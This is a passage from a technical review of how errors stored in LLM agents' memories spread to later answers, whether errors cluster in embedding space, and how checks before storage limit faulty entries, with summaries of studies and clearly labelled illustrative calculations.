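The appendix's formula for the driving task compares the agent's path with the true path, which would measure accuracy rather than imitation. This is probably a mistake, because the main text describes a comparison with the retrieved record.

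Xiong and colleagues found that when an agent's new input is similar to one retrieved from memory, its output tends to be similar to the retrieved output too. They call this experience-following. As the memories grew, the agents found closer matches for their queries, and their outputs became more like the retrieved ones. In the driving task, both similarities stayed low when the memory was fixed. All three agents showed experience-following, and the driving agent also showed it when it ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

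They describe the correlation as strong, but they support this with plots and give no coefficient. Each plotted point is also a running average over all queries so far. Two quantities that both rise during a run will look closely related in such a plot, even if they are only weakly linked on any single query.

The peer-reviewed version, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim. Slides on the paper for a Japanese reading group, *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (Ida, 2026), describe a coefficient for each way of choosing what to store. The coefficient was low only for the fixed memory, and it was higher when a language model chose what to store than when the researchers used the true answers. Ida suggests this may be because the judging model accepts the kind of output it favours, the agent imitates that output, and the judge then accepts the imitations.

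A correlation is not enough to show whether the agents copy, because similar questions often have similar correct answers. Two questions that differ only in the name of a drug need almost the same code, so even an agent with no memory would write similar code for both. To isolate copying, an experiment has to keep the question the same and change the rest of the prompt.

### Do models copy errors that they can see?

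Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, ran this kind of experiment on 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The models attempted each problem on its own, and then with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them before writing a new one. The researchers chose problems that their reference models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected 16 answers per problem. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

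| Task and model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Game of 24, Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025, Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost far less than the open models. Cheng and colleagues tested the first two only on competition mathematics because of the cost. The AIME 2025 results cover 13 problems, so a loss of two to six points is hard to tell from noise. The open models' losses across 653 Game of 24 puzzles are too large to be noise.

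The Game of 24 also let the researchers measure copying. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. For example, 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) and 8 + (7 + 7 − 11) differ by one change. Solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without it. The puzzle was the same both times, so similarity between questions cannot explain the difference.

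Even when the prompt said that the draft was wrong, most models scored well below their results without a draft, and their solutions still resembled the draft. In cases where the model had itself recognised the draft as wrong, two OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored far below its result without a draft. Some models may therefore repeat the mistakes in a stored attempt even if the memory labels it "failed".

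*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) considers why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. The model may not understand the error message, in which case a clearer message or a better model would help. Alternatively, the text of the failed call may make the model more likely to write the same text again, regardless of the error message. The system would then have to remove the call from the prompt or block the model from generating it again.

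Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that reasoning can remove the effect, at least in a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

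The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on the hundredth turn. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. The scoring rule didn't penalize models for carrying an old error forward, so the lower scores came from new errors. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose models also reasoned before answering. The difference is probably in how the models used the earlier text. In the adding task, the models' written reasoning did not refer back to past answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave their models a full solution to the problem at hand and told them to check it. An external memory is closer to Cheng and colleagues' setup, since the system puts the entries in the prompt for the model to use,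 but the stored answer usually belongs to a similar question rather than the same one.

Being good at a problem doesn't always protect a model from wrong answers earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without such answers. It ranked the problems by accuracy in each condition and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same. For Google's small Gemma 2 9B on graduate-level science questions, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong answers, 0.07 after five and about 0 after ten. By then, the model's normal accuracy on a problem gave no indication of its accuracy after reading the errors. On a different test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.73 after two wrong answers, so its normal accuracy was still a good guide.

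### Errors that build up over a run

These experiments cover a single prompt. Xiong and colleagues also studied what happens over a whole run, when the agent's answers become examples for later queries. They compared four rules for adding to the memory:

- store nothing, so that the memory keeps only its correct starting records;
- store every attempt;
- store the attempts that a language model accepts;
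- store the attempts that agree closely enough with the true answer, which stands in for a careful human judge.

One experiment measured the harm from wrong records by running the driving agent in pairs. Both versions in a pair retrieved the same examples for each query, but one received them with the paths the agent had planned and the other with the true paths. The versions therefore differed only in the error in the stored outputs.

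Under each rule that added records, the version with the agent's own paths did worse from the start than the version with the true paths. The gap widened over the run when the agent stored everything or stored whatever the language model accepted. It narrowed under the strict rule, and after roughly 2,000 queries the agent did slightly better with its own paths. Xiong and colleagues show these results as curves without stating the size of the gaps, and they ran the comparison only on the driving agent.

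Once the true paths were in place, the agent performed about equally well whether it stored everything or only what the language model accepted, even though storing everything made the memory almost twice as large. This also suggests that wrong outputs did more damage than the number of records.

Errors that cause further errors could explain the widening gap, but so could the growing share of the agent's own attempts in its memory. The memory started with 180 correct records and grew to 2,125 records in total when the agent stored everything. This shift would widen the gap even if the attempts at the end of the run were no worse than those at the beginning. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the quality of records written under the influence of faulty examples with that of records written from a clean memory.

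The strict rule's late lead is odd, because success means staying close to the true path. Ida points out that the true path is the one a human driver took, which isn't always the best, and suggests that the agent's own selected attempts may make better examples. They may also be easier for the model to imitate. In the published version, Xiong and colleagues added a synthetic task in which the agent predicts the output of a hidden linear function. The true answers in that task are exact, and the agent's own records never worked better.

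Xiong and colleagues also added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's starting records, then ran the first 500 test queries. Performance dropped quickly, even when the agent stored nothing new. A fixed memory cannot accumulate errors, so the drop in that case must have come directly from the noisy records. This is clear evidence that stored errors cause wrong answers, the first half of the loop, but the experiment does not test whether those answers lead to more errors.

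### Planting a known error

Most of the evidence so far concerns past attempts, but *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested heuristics. GPT-5.5 wrote these as pairs of rules for AppWorld's phone and email tasks. Each pair gave a correct and an incorrect procedure for the same kind of task. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 randomly chosen tasks under three conditions. It succeeded on 23% of them without any rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones.

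With 30 tasks, these rates amount to about 7, 12 and 6 successes. The agent completed five more tasks with the correct rules than without them, and one fewer with the incorrect rules, which could easily be chance. Even the difference of 20 percentage points between correct and incorrect rules is less than twice its standard error, which is about 12 points if we treat the runs as independent samples. A task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but Wang and colleagues publish only the totals. The rules also stayed fixed during the test, so the test measures how a wrong rule affects an answer, but not what the system would have stored afterwards.

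Larger tests with single planted errors found more harm, but they used memories of facts. *StateWise* (2026) describes 150 cases in which an agent had to act on stored information. The researchers changed one record and kept everything else the same. The corrupted record made the agent complete fewer tasks and take unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm but did not fully restore performance, because the agent then lacked a fact it needed. Deleting a heuristic is less of a problem, since a model can often solve the task without one.

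*MemDoctor* (2026) traces planted errors from memory to answer in long dialogues that include images. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record or image supported the right answer, and by 10 points when one did.

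In conversation, an error can also spread when a wrong answer changes what the user asks next. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates this effect from that of a wrong record staying in memory. The relative size of the two effects depended on the model and the type of information. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, errors about a user's preferences lasted longest, mainly because they stayed in memory. Changed questions contributed more to errors about plans and routines. For another small model, OLMo3-7B, errors about plans lasted longest, and both effects contributed.

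An error spread most completely in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), where a model kept a running ledger over up to eight steps. After each step, the model compressed its work into a short memory, and the next step started from that memory. The researchers planted one wrong subtotal at the beginning. In the longest chains, a Llama model got an average of 7.3 of the 8 later results wrong, and Claude Sonnet got 7.0 wrong. A later correction repaired at most 19% of the damage because the memory no longer contained the original figures. Identical chains without the planted error had no wrong results.

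A ledger is close to a worst case because each total depends on the one before it, so the model cannot correct an error once the original figures are gone. Queries to a strategy memory are usually separate problems, and the model can often work out a new answer from the question alone, which provides what *MemDoctor* calls alternative evidence.

### An illustrative model of growth

Simple arithmetic shows when errors multiply and when they die out. The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose the system retrieves one faulty entry for n later queries. Without the entry, the model answers a share p₀ of them correctly, and with it only a share p₋. The entry then causes

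n(p₀ − p₋)

extra errors. With n = 36, p₀ = 0.6 and p₋ = 0.3, this gives 36 × 0.3 = 10.8. The model gets 25.2 of the 36 queries wrong on average, but it would have got 14.4 of them wrong anyway.

These extra errors affect later answers only if the system stores them. If it stores a fraction *a* of its wrong answers, each faulty entry leads to 10.8*a* new faulty entries. Epidemiologists reason the same way about infections. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case and shrinks if each causes fewer than one.

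- If the system stores every answer, a = 1 and each faulty entry leads to 10.8 more.
- If a check lets through 5% of wrong answers, a = 0.05 and each faulty entry leads to 0.54 more. Those lead to 0.29, then 0.16, and so on. The whole chain adds about 1.2 faulty entries to the original one.
- The dividing line is a = 1/10.8, or about 9%.

The threshold depends on n as much as on the check. If similar queries were ten times as common, each faulty entry would produce 5.4 new ones with the same 5% check.

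Growth at the higher rate cannot last. With a = 1, the 10.8 new entries would each produce another 10.8, or about 117 in all, but the example has only 36 similar queries. Later entries also have fewer queries left to affect. More importantly, the prompt has room for only a few entries, so a new faulty entry often replaces an old one in the search results. If the model is already following one bad example, a second reduces its accuracy only a little further. Correct answers also enter the memory and take up some of the room in the prompt.

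We can work out where the growth stops. Assume that the system retrieves one entry per query and stores every answer, and that the model answers correctly with probability p₊ = 0.7 after reading a correct entry. If a share f of the entries is faulty, the share of new answers that are wrong is

(1 − p₊) + f(p₊ − p₋) = 0.3 + 0.4f.

If the memory starts with no errors (f = 0), 30% of the new answers are wrong. If these answers replace the old entries, 42% of the next round's answers are wrong, then 47% and 49%. The share settles at 50%, because a memory with 50% wrong entries produces 50% wrong answers (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). If every entry starts out wrong, the share falls toward the same level, through 70%, 58% and 53%. If the system keeps its old entries, the share changes more slowly but ends in the same place. Adding the 5% check to this model lowers the final share to about 2%.

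Researchers have started to measure the steady share of faulty entries in real systems whose memories keep updating and replacing their contents. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites one such study by Yang and colleagues, who ran tests on AlfWorld and another set of agent tasks. Wang and colleagues also caution that errors in a memory do not inevitably amplify.

### How many faulty entries can a memory tolerate?

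A memory with some faulty entries can still be better than none. In the same model, the average accuracy with a share f of faulty entries is p₊(1 − f) + p₋f. The memory stops helping when this equals p₀, the accuracy without it:

p₊ − f(p₊ − p₋) = p₀, so f = (p₊ − p₀)/(p₊ − p₋).

With the invented numbers, the break-even share is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. A system that stored everything would end up with 50% of its entries faulty and would answer 50% of queries correctly, compared with 60% for a model with no memory.

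The break-even share is much higher with the AppWorld rates. With p₊ = 0.40, p₀ = 0.23 and p₋ = 0.20, it is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85. Taken literally, this means the agent would benefit from a library in which up to 85% of the rules were wrong, because a correct rule helped it much more than an incorrect one hurt it.

A difference of one task would change that figure considerably. The break-even share would be about 71% if the agent had solved one fewer task with the incorrect rules, and 100% if it had solved one more, because the incorrect rules would then have done no harm.

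The calculation also leaves out several things that would probably lower the break-even share in practice. It assumes that the agent is as likely to retrieve a correct rule as an incorrect one of the same kind, and that it reads one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 wrote the incorrect rules on purpose, and an agent may find those easier to dismiss than a plausible mistake from its own experience. The calculation also counts all failures equally, although an agent that follows a wrong rule may do something worse than leave a task unfinished, as the unsafe actions in *StateWise* show. Finally, the library in the AppWorld test never changed. In a memory that stores the agent's own results, incorrect rules also increase the share of faulty entries, so a library that starts below the break-even point may later rise above it.

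## Do errors and their corrections cluster in embedding space?

A stored error does the most damage when many similar questions follow and the same mistake fits all of them. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that this is common, writing that "errors and their corrections often cluster in a latent embedding space". In their view, a good heuristic for a group of related queries also helps with close neighbours, and a faulty one can spread to them too.

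Their statement combines two claims:

- Error clustering: the questions a model gets wrong lie near one another, and so do the questions it gets right.
- Heuristic transfer: a heuristic that works on one question also works on its neighbours, and a heuristic that fails on one question also fails on its neighbours.

Either claim could be true without the other. A model might fail ten neighbouring chemistry questions for ten different reasons, so no single lesson would fix them all. Conversely, GPT-4o's few right answers on the Game of 24 with the plain prompt may have been scattered at random, yet one stored solver worked on almost every puzzle.

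If heuristics transfer, good and bad ones reach the same questions, because retrieval ranks past questions by similarity and ignores whether the answers were right. Their effects may still differ in size. In the AppWorld test by Wang and colleagues, correct rules seemed to help more than incorrect ones hurt.

The order of the questions matters too. Suzgun and colleagues suggest presenting related questions early, so that the memory collects useful strategies sooner. With that order, an early mistake could also affect more questions.

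### The t-SNE plot

Suzgun and colleagues support the claim with a plot of the GPQA-Diamond questions. According to the caption, correct and incorrect answers often cluster, but the paper gives no statistic for this. The version presented at EACL repeats the claim and the plot, also without a statistic.

They made the plot with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. It works in three steps:

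1. For each question i, t-SNE turns the distances to all other questions into probabilities. The probability for question j is proportional to exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. The method chooses each width σᵢ so that every question has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. Averaging the two directions for each pair and rescaling gives a value pᵢⱼ.
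2. It places the questions on the page, often at random, and calculates similar values qᵢⱼ from the distances there, using 1/(1 + d²) in place of the exponential.
3. It moves the points step by step to reduce the total mismatch, Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

This sum mainly penalises pairs that are close in the data but far apart in the plot. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to it. The opposite mistake, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, subtracts 0.02 and is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must sum to 1. The plot therefore preserves close neighbours fairly well, but the distance between two groups can mean very little. The size of a group is also unreliable, because the method adjusts σᵢ to the local density. A different perplexity or starting position can change the plot, and with a low perplexity even random data can form clumps.

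A larger problem is that t-SNE arranges the questions without using the right and wrong labels. The groups in the plot probably reflect subject matter, such as physics or organic chemistry, and the reader has to judge by eye whether the labels match these groups. Some patches of a single label will appear by chance. Suppose a model answers 60% of the 198 questions correctly, roughly Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the plain prompt, and the errors are scattered at random. The chance that a question and its four nearest neighbours all have the same label is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%, so this would be true of about 17 questions.

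The plot also shows little about corrections. A correction is a question that the model gets wrong without the memory and right with it, so finding one requires two sets of answers. Claude gained a net 18 questions on GPQA-Diamond between the plain prompt and the retrieval version. Even if the plot marked those questions, it would be hard to tell by eye whether 18 points clustered more than they would by chance.

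### Testing for clusters

A proper test uses the original embeddings instead of the plot. For each question, we count how many of its nearest neighbours share its label, right or wrong. We then shuffle the labels among the questions many times and recount after each shuffle. If the errors cluster, neighbours will share labels more often in the real data than in nearly all of the shuffles.

Take eight questions that form four pairs of nearest neighbours. A model gets five right (R) and three wrong (W):

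| Pair | Labels | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, R | Yes |
| 2 | W, W | Yes |
| 3 | R, R | Yes |
| 4 | W, R | No |

Three of the four pairs match, but this is no evidence of clustering, because randomly placed wrong answers would produce the same result 43% of the time. There are 56 ways to place three wrong answers among eight questions. In 24 of them, two wrong answers share a pair and three pairs match. In the other 32, the wrong answers fall in three different pairs and only one pair matches. The average match rate is 46%. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, fewer than one in a hundred random shuffles of the labels would match as often as the real ones.

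The shuffling also has to account for differences in difficulty between subjects. For example, suppose a test is half biology and half chemistry, and a model answers 80% of the biology questions and 40% of the chemistry questions correctly. Within each subject the errors are random, and every question's neighbours come from its own subject. Neighbours' labels then match 68% of the time in biology (0.8² + 0.2²) and 52% of the time in chemistry (0.4² + 0.6²), for an average of 60%. Shuffling all the labels together gives 52%. The 8-point difference arises only because chemistry is harder, and shuffling within each subject would remove it.

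Testing whether heuristics transfer requires a different experiment. A researcher would write a heuristic based on one question, then test the model with and without it on questions near to and far from the original in embedding space. If the heuristic transfers, its effect should be largest on the nearest questions. Nobody seems to have published this test for a strategy memory.

### What neighbouring questions have in common

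The closest thing to the neighbour test comes from research on model routing, which tries to send each question to the language model most likely to answer it well. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) embedded questions from four test collections with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and compared each question with its 20 nearest neighbours. For each pair, it measured how similar a pool of models' scores were on the two questions. When answers are either right or wrong, this is the share of models with the same outcome on both questions. The table gives the results in percent.

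| Collection | Similar scores, random pairs | Similar scores, neighbours | Same source, random pairs | Same source, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedLLM | 53.3 | 61.4 | 3.9 | 49.5 |
| Nine-by-30k | 53.0 | 59.7 | 6.7 | 69.5 |
| R2-Bench | 62.7 | 71.4 | 30.1 | 85.6 |
| CARROT | 61.8 | 70.0 | 29.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 57.7 | 65.6 | 17.6 | 72.3 |

Neighbours had more similar scores than random pairs in all four collections, by an average of 7.9 points. This modest effect supports error clustering, but differences in difficulty between datasets may explain much of it. Each collection combines questions from many older datasets, and the last two columns show that neighbours usually came from the same one. If some datasets are harder than others, neighbours will have similar scores even if errors are random within each dataset. In the biology and chemistry example, a difference in difficulty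 alone produced a gap of 8 points. The published results don't include a comparison with random questions from the same dataset, which would separate the two explanations.

Lu and colleagues' main method replaced the embedding with 128 text patterns that count things like digits, brackets, line breaks and mathematical symbols. They told the model that wrote the patterns not to use topical vocabulary. Neighbours by this measure had 64.6% similar scores, only one point less than with the embeddings. Most of the effect can therefore come from the surface form of a question, which often reveals the dataset it came from. Similar surface form is not enough for a heuristic to transfer, because two questions can have the same layout and require different reasoning.

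The researchers also selected neighbours using a router they had trained on the models' scores. With the same embeddings, these neighbours' scores were 65.5% similar, so training the similarity measure on actual results did not improve it.

### Predicting which model will be right

A nearest-neighbour router looks up past questions similar to the new one and chooses the model that did best on them. If models' performance on similar questions were unrelated, this would work no better than ignoring the question.

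Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that nearest-neighbour routing works about as well as more complicated methods. Li scored routers on a combination of accuracy and cost, with a maximum of 100. Averaged over ten sets of models and tasks, choosing a model at random scored 40.4, a router using 100 neighbours scored 52.7, and a small neural network scored 51.7. Choosing the best model for every question would have scored 64.9.

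With 10 neighbours instead of 100, the score fell to 49.2. On one set of Qwen2.5 models it was 39.7, below the 42.0 for random choice. Ten results give a noisier estimate of accuracy than a hundred. If a model is right half the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points over ten independent questions and 5 points over a hundred. Dynamic Cheatsheet retrieves only three past questions. It uses their content rather than averaging their scores, but three neighbours are still a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

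Li also reports that the farther apart two questions are in embedding space, the less the same models tend to do well on both. Li measured this agreement for each pair of questions, then grouped the pairs by embedding distance. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and −0.875 on GSM (school mathematics problems). These results are stronger evidence than the t-SNE plot, and differences between datasets cannot explain them because each correlation was measured within a single dataset.

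But the correlations probably exaggerate how much distance matters for any one pair of questions. The description suggests that Li calculated them from group averages, which hide the variation within each group. If average agreement fell in a straight line from 0.30 for the closest pairs to 0.25 for the most distant, the correlation would be −1, even though distance made little difference. Li's measure is also based on which models do better than others, so it could be high for two questions even if one was much harder.

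*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the Rice University group, reports less encouraging results. It compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The nearest-neighbour router came within 0.1 points of the best average accuracy, but even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. The routers mostly picked models that were strong overall, and were poor at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. They chose a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on questions that few models could answer as on easy ones.

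Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this gap. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on one benchmark and used the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained. But routing is an imperfect test of error clustering. If every model fails on the same group of questions, the errors cluster strongly, but a router has no better model to send those questions to.

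If errors form small, tight clusters, more training data should help a nearest-neighbour router, because each new question would have closer neighbours. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions and used a larger embedding model, but the router improved by only 0.49 points.

This doesn't rule out small clusters, because neighbours get closer very slowly as questions are added to high-dimensional data. If the data effectively vary in d directions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2ᵈ times as many questions. Li estimated d at between 2 and 28 for one benchmark. With d = 10, the larger training set would bring neighbours only about 23% closer. A memory built from a few hundred varied questions contains far fewer possible matches, so the nearest one may not be very near.

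### Similar questions that need different methods

The questions "How many patients received aspirin?" and "How many times did patients receive aspirin?" would probably have very similar embeddings, but code that counts prescriptions is wrong for the first and right for the second. A heuristic can therefore fail on one question and work on another with a similar embedding. This happened in the grid puzzles of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, where a heuristic about the most common shape misled GPT-5.4 on a puzzle about the largest shape.

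Xiong and colleagues found a related problem in their agents, which they call misaligned experience replay. Some records look similar to the current query, but whenever the system retrieves them, the agent's output is unlike the stored one. This exception to experience-following could mean that the agent rightly ignored an unsuitable example, or that the example confused it. In both cases, a similar input was not enough to make the stored solution reusable. Xiong and colleagues also use the term for outdated and irrelevant records.

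Retrieval also had mixed results on GPQA-Diamond, the test set in the t-SNE plot. When the system pasted similar past questions and answers into the prompt, Claude answered seven more questions correctly than with an empty memory, and GPT-4o answered four fewer. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Suzgun and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's losses partly to poor retrieval choices, which they consider a particular risk when questions are diverse or only loosely related.

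One alternative is to match questions by type before comparing their text. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared memory for several models by comparing their successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Each entry contains a principle to follow and a mistake to avoid. For a new question, a language model assigns a category and subcategory, and the system searches only the entries with the same labels. It then keeps the entries that came from comparisons involving the current model and ranks them by similarity to the question.

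In one example from Suzgun and colleagues, a model had treated dependent events as independent in a probability problem. The resulting memory entry helped it avoid the same mistake on another problem that it had got wrong without the memory. This matches their description of shared errors and corrections, but it is a single chosen case.

Chang and colleagues compared their method with two that don't use categories. One searched the whole memory by embedding similarity, and the other asked the model to pick the most relevant past tasks. Searching within a category worked better than both. They chart the results but don't give the numbers in the text. The comparison may also reflect a difference in ranking, because according to the appendix their own method ranks entries by shared words (TF-IDF) instead of embeddings. The results are therefore evidence that categories help, but only weak evidence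 of how much.

In another analysis, GPT-4o-mini labelled the topic and error type of attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, at problems from the MATH500 test. Four topics related to algebra had similar mixes of errors, while the mixes for number theory and for counting and probability were different. This suggests that a warning from one algebra problem may be useful on another. However, GPT-4o-mini assigned both labels, so any association it makes between topics and errors could have influenced the result. Similar mixes of errors also don't show that two particular problems lead to the same mistake.

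### How far similarity predicts shared error

The average results from *Routing Without Embeddings* allow a rough estimate. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. Two random questions then have the same outcome 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), close to the measured average of 57.7%. Let x be the chance that the model gets a question wrong if it got a neighbouring question wrong. The chance that the two outcomes match is

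0.7 − 0.3(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.4 + 0.6x.

Adding the measured 7.9 points to the 58% gives 65.9%, so x is about 0.43. An error on one question therefore raises the chance of an error on a neighbour from 30% to 43%, and the model still gets 57% of such neighbours right. This estimate treats a pool of models as one typical model. It also averages over 20 neighbours, so the chance of an error could be higher for near-duplicates.

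Errors that cluster this weakly can still become a serious problem once a model uses a memory. The routing studies measured errors made without one. A faulty heuristic in memory can also cause errors on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly, as the grid puzzles show. Retrieval returns the same entry for similar questions, so a faulty entry could create a cluster of errors that wasn't there before. Running the neighbour test on a model's answers with and without its memory would show whether this happens.

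## Can a check before storage keep faulty heuristics out?

If one faulty entry can mislead a model on every similar question, the simplest defence is to keep it out of the memory. Selective addition does this with an evaluator π, which takes a query q and the agent's output e and returns 1 to accept the attempt or 0 to reject it. The system stores the pair only when π(q, e) = 1. With a very accurate evaluator, this can turn a harmful memory into a useful one. But most available evaluators let many wrong attempts through, and some heuristics do harm even though they succeed on the task.

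### What can serve as the evaluator

Evaluators differ mainly in how much they know that the agent didn't. This is a rough order from weakest to strongest:

- **Self-judgement.** The agent decides whether its own attempt is right. Whatever misunderstanding led to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.
- **A second model.** A separate model call reads the task and the attempt. It may notice a slip, but it doesn't have the true answer, and it may share the agent's blind spots.
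- **Agreement among samples.** The model attempts the same task several times, and the system stores a result only if the attempts agree. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses a check of this kind for facts that an agent wants to remember.
- **Program execution.** The system runs the agent's code or a set of tests. This catches crashes and failed tests, but code that counts prescriptions instead of patients runs without an error.
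- **The true answer.** This catches every wrong final answer, but a deployed system rarely has it. An attempt can also reach the right answer by a wrong method.

Requiring samples to agree keeps out wrong answers only if the model's mistakes vary. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the system stores an answer only when three independent attempts match (the numbers are invented). If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, the attempts agree on the right answer 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and on a wrong one 0.3% of the time (10 × 0.07³), so about 11% of the stored answers are wrong. But if the model makes one particular mistake 60% of the time, the attempts agree on that mistake 21.6% of the time, and about 89% of the stored answers are wrong.

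A more thorough check can also reject more sound memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes "accumulated verification noise", in which a sound memory becomes less likely to pass as the verifier has to make more correct judgements about it. If a sound memory passes each check 95% of the time and the checks are independent, it passes all of them 77% of the time when there are five and 60% of the time when there are ten.

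### Four storage rules compared

Xiong and colleagues ran their three agents under each of the four storage rules described earlier. The table gives the success rate in percent, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
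| Store what a model accepts | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Store what matches the true answer | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Storing everything gave worse results than storing nothing on the health records and driving tasks. The true-answer rule gave the best results on all three tasks and more than doubled accuracy on health records. The rule simulates a human reviewer, but a real reviewer would make mistakes, so these figures are closer to a best case.

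The network agent's score hardly changed with what its memory contained. With the true-answer rule, it gave 37 more correct answers out of 1,200 than with the fixed memory. That is a gain of 3.1 percentage points, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points. When it stored everything, it gave only three fewer correct answers than with the fixed memory.

In the driving task, the model and the true-answer rule built memories of almost the same size, but the agent's success rates differed by 14 points. With the records the model chose, the agent did worse than with no new records.

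Part of the problem may be that the judge's standard differed from the test's. The researchers prompted the judge to check whether the path headed broadly towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions, and told it that steady forward movement might count as a success. But they scored the agent on how far its path was from the one a human driver had taken, so a path that was safe by the judge's standard could still fail the test.

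The health-records result is harder to explain. The evaluator there was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, so the agent was judging its own work. This check let the agent add 1,781 records during the run, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,031 of the new records, or 58%, must have contained wrong answers. Even so, accuracy was more than twice as high as when the agent stored everything.

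One possible explanation, which Xiong and colleagues don't test, is that the signal kept out attempts that the agent never finished. These may be especially bad examples, because an agent that imitates them may not finish its own task either. If so, a check can help by keeping out the most damaging records even when it is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What an imperfect check lets through

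A formula extends the earlier comparison of a strong and a weak model with the same curator. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, r the share of right attempts that the check accepts, and w the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The faulty share of the new entries is

(1 − p)w / (pr + (1 − p)w).

If a check accepts 90% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time will store 45 right entries and 20 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so 31% of its memory will be faulty. The table also covers a stronger and a weaker model.

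| Attempts that are right | Faulty share without a check | Faulty share with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 15% | 85% | 72% |

*ConsistencyGate* calls the faulty share the memory contamination rate. It defines admission precision as one minus that rate, and admission recall as the share of correct candidates that the check accepts. In the middle row, precision is 69% and recall is 90%. A stricter check usually raises precision and lowers recall, so reporting only one can make a check look better than it is.

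In every row, the check multiplies the ratio of wrong entries to right ones by w/r, which is 0.44 here. A model that is right 15% of the time starts with 5.7 wrong attempts for each right one, and the check reduces this only to 2.5. A check that accepts 90% of right attempts can keep the faulty share down to 10% only if it accepts at most 10% of the wrong attempts from a model that is right half the time, or less than 2% from one that is right 15% of the time.

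Weak models therefore tend to gain least from a memory with an imperfect check, since they need a stricter evaluator to reach the same share of faulty heuristics. But an agent with a low starting score can still gain a lot. The health-records agent had the lowest score with a fixed memory and gained the most from the true-answer rule, 22 points.

These figures leave out the effect of faulty entries on later attempts. The illustrative model of growth above includes that effect, and in it the 90%/40% check would lower the final faulty share from 50% to about 22%. The language model would then answer 61% of queries correctly, compared with 60% with no memory, so the check would stop the memory from lowering accuracy but leave it with almost no benefit.

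### Keeping lessons from failures

A system doesn't have to throw away the attempts that its evaluator rejects. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, use the evaluator to decide what kind of lesson to write:

1. The agent retrieves lessons from similar past tasks and attempts the new task.
2. A language model reads the task and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without the true answer.
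3. From a success, a model extracts strategies that worked. From a failure, it extracts mistakes to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself.
4. The system adds the lessons to the memory without merging or deleting anything.

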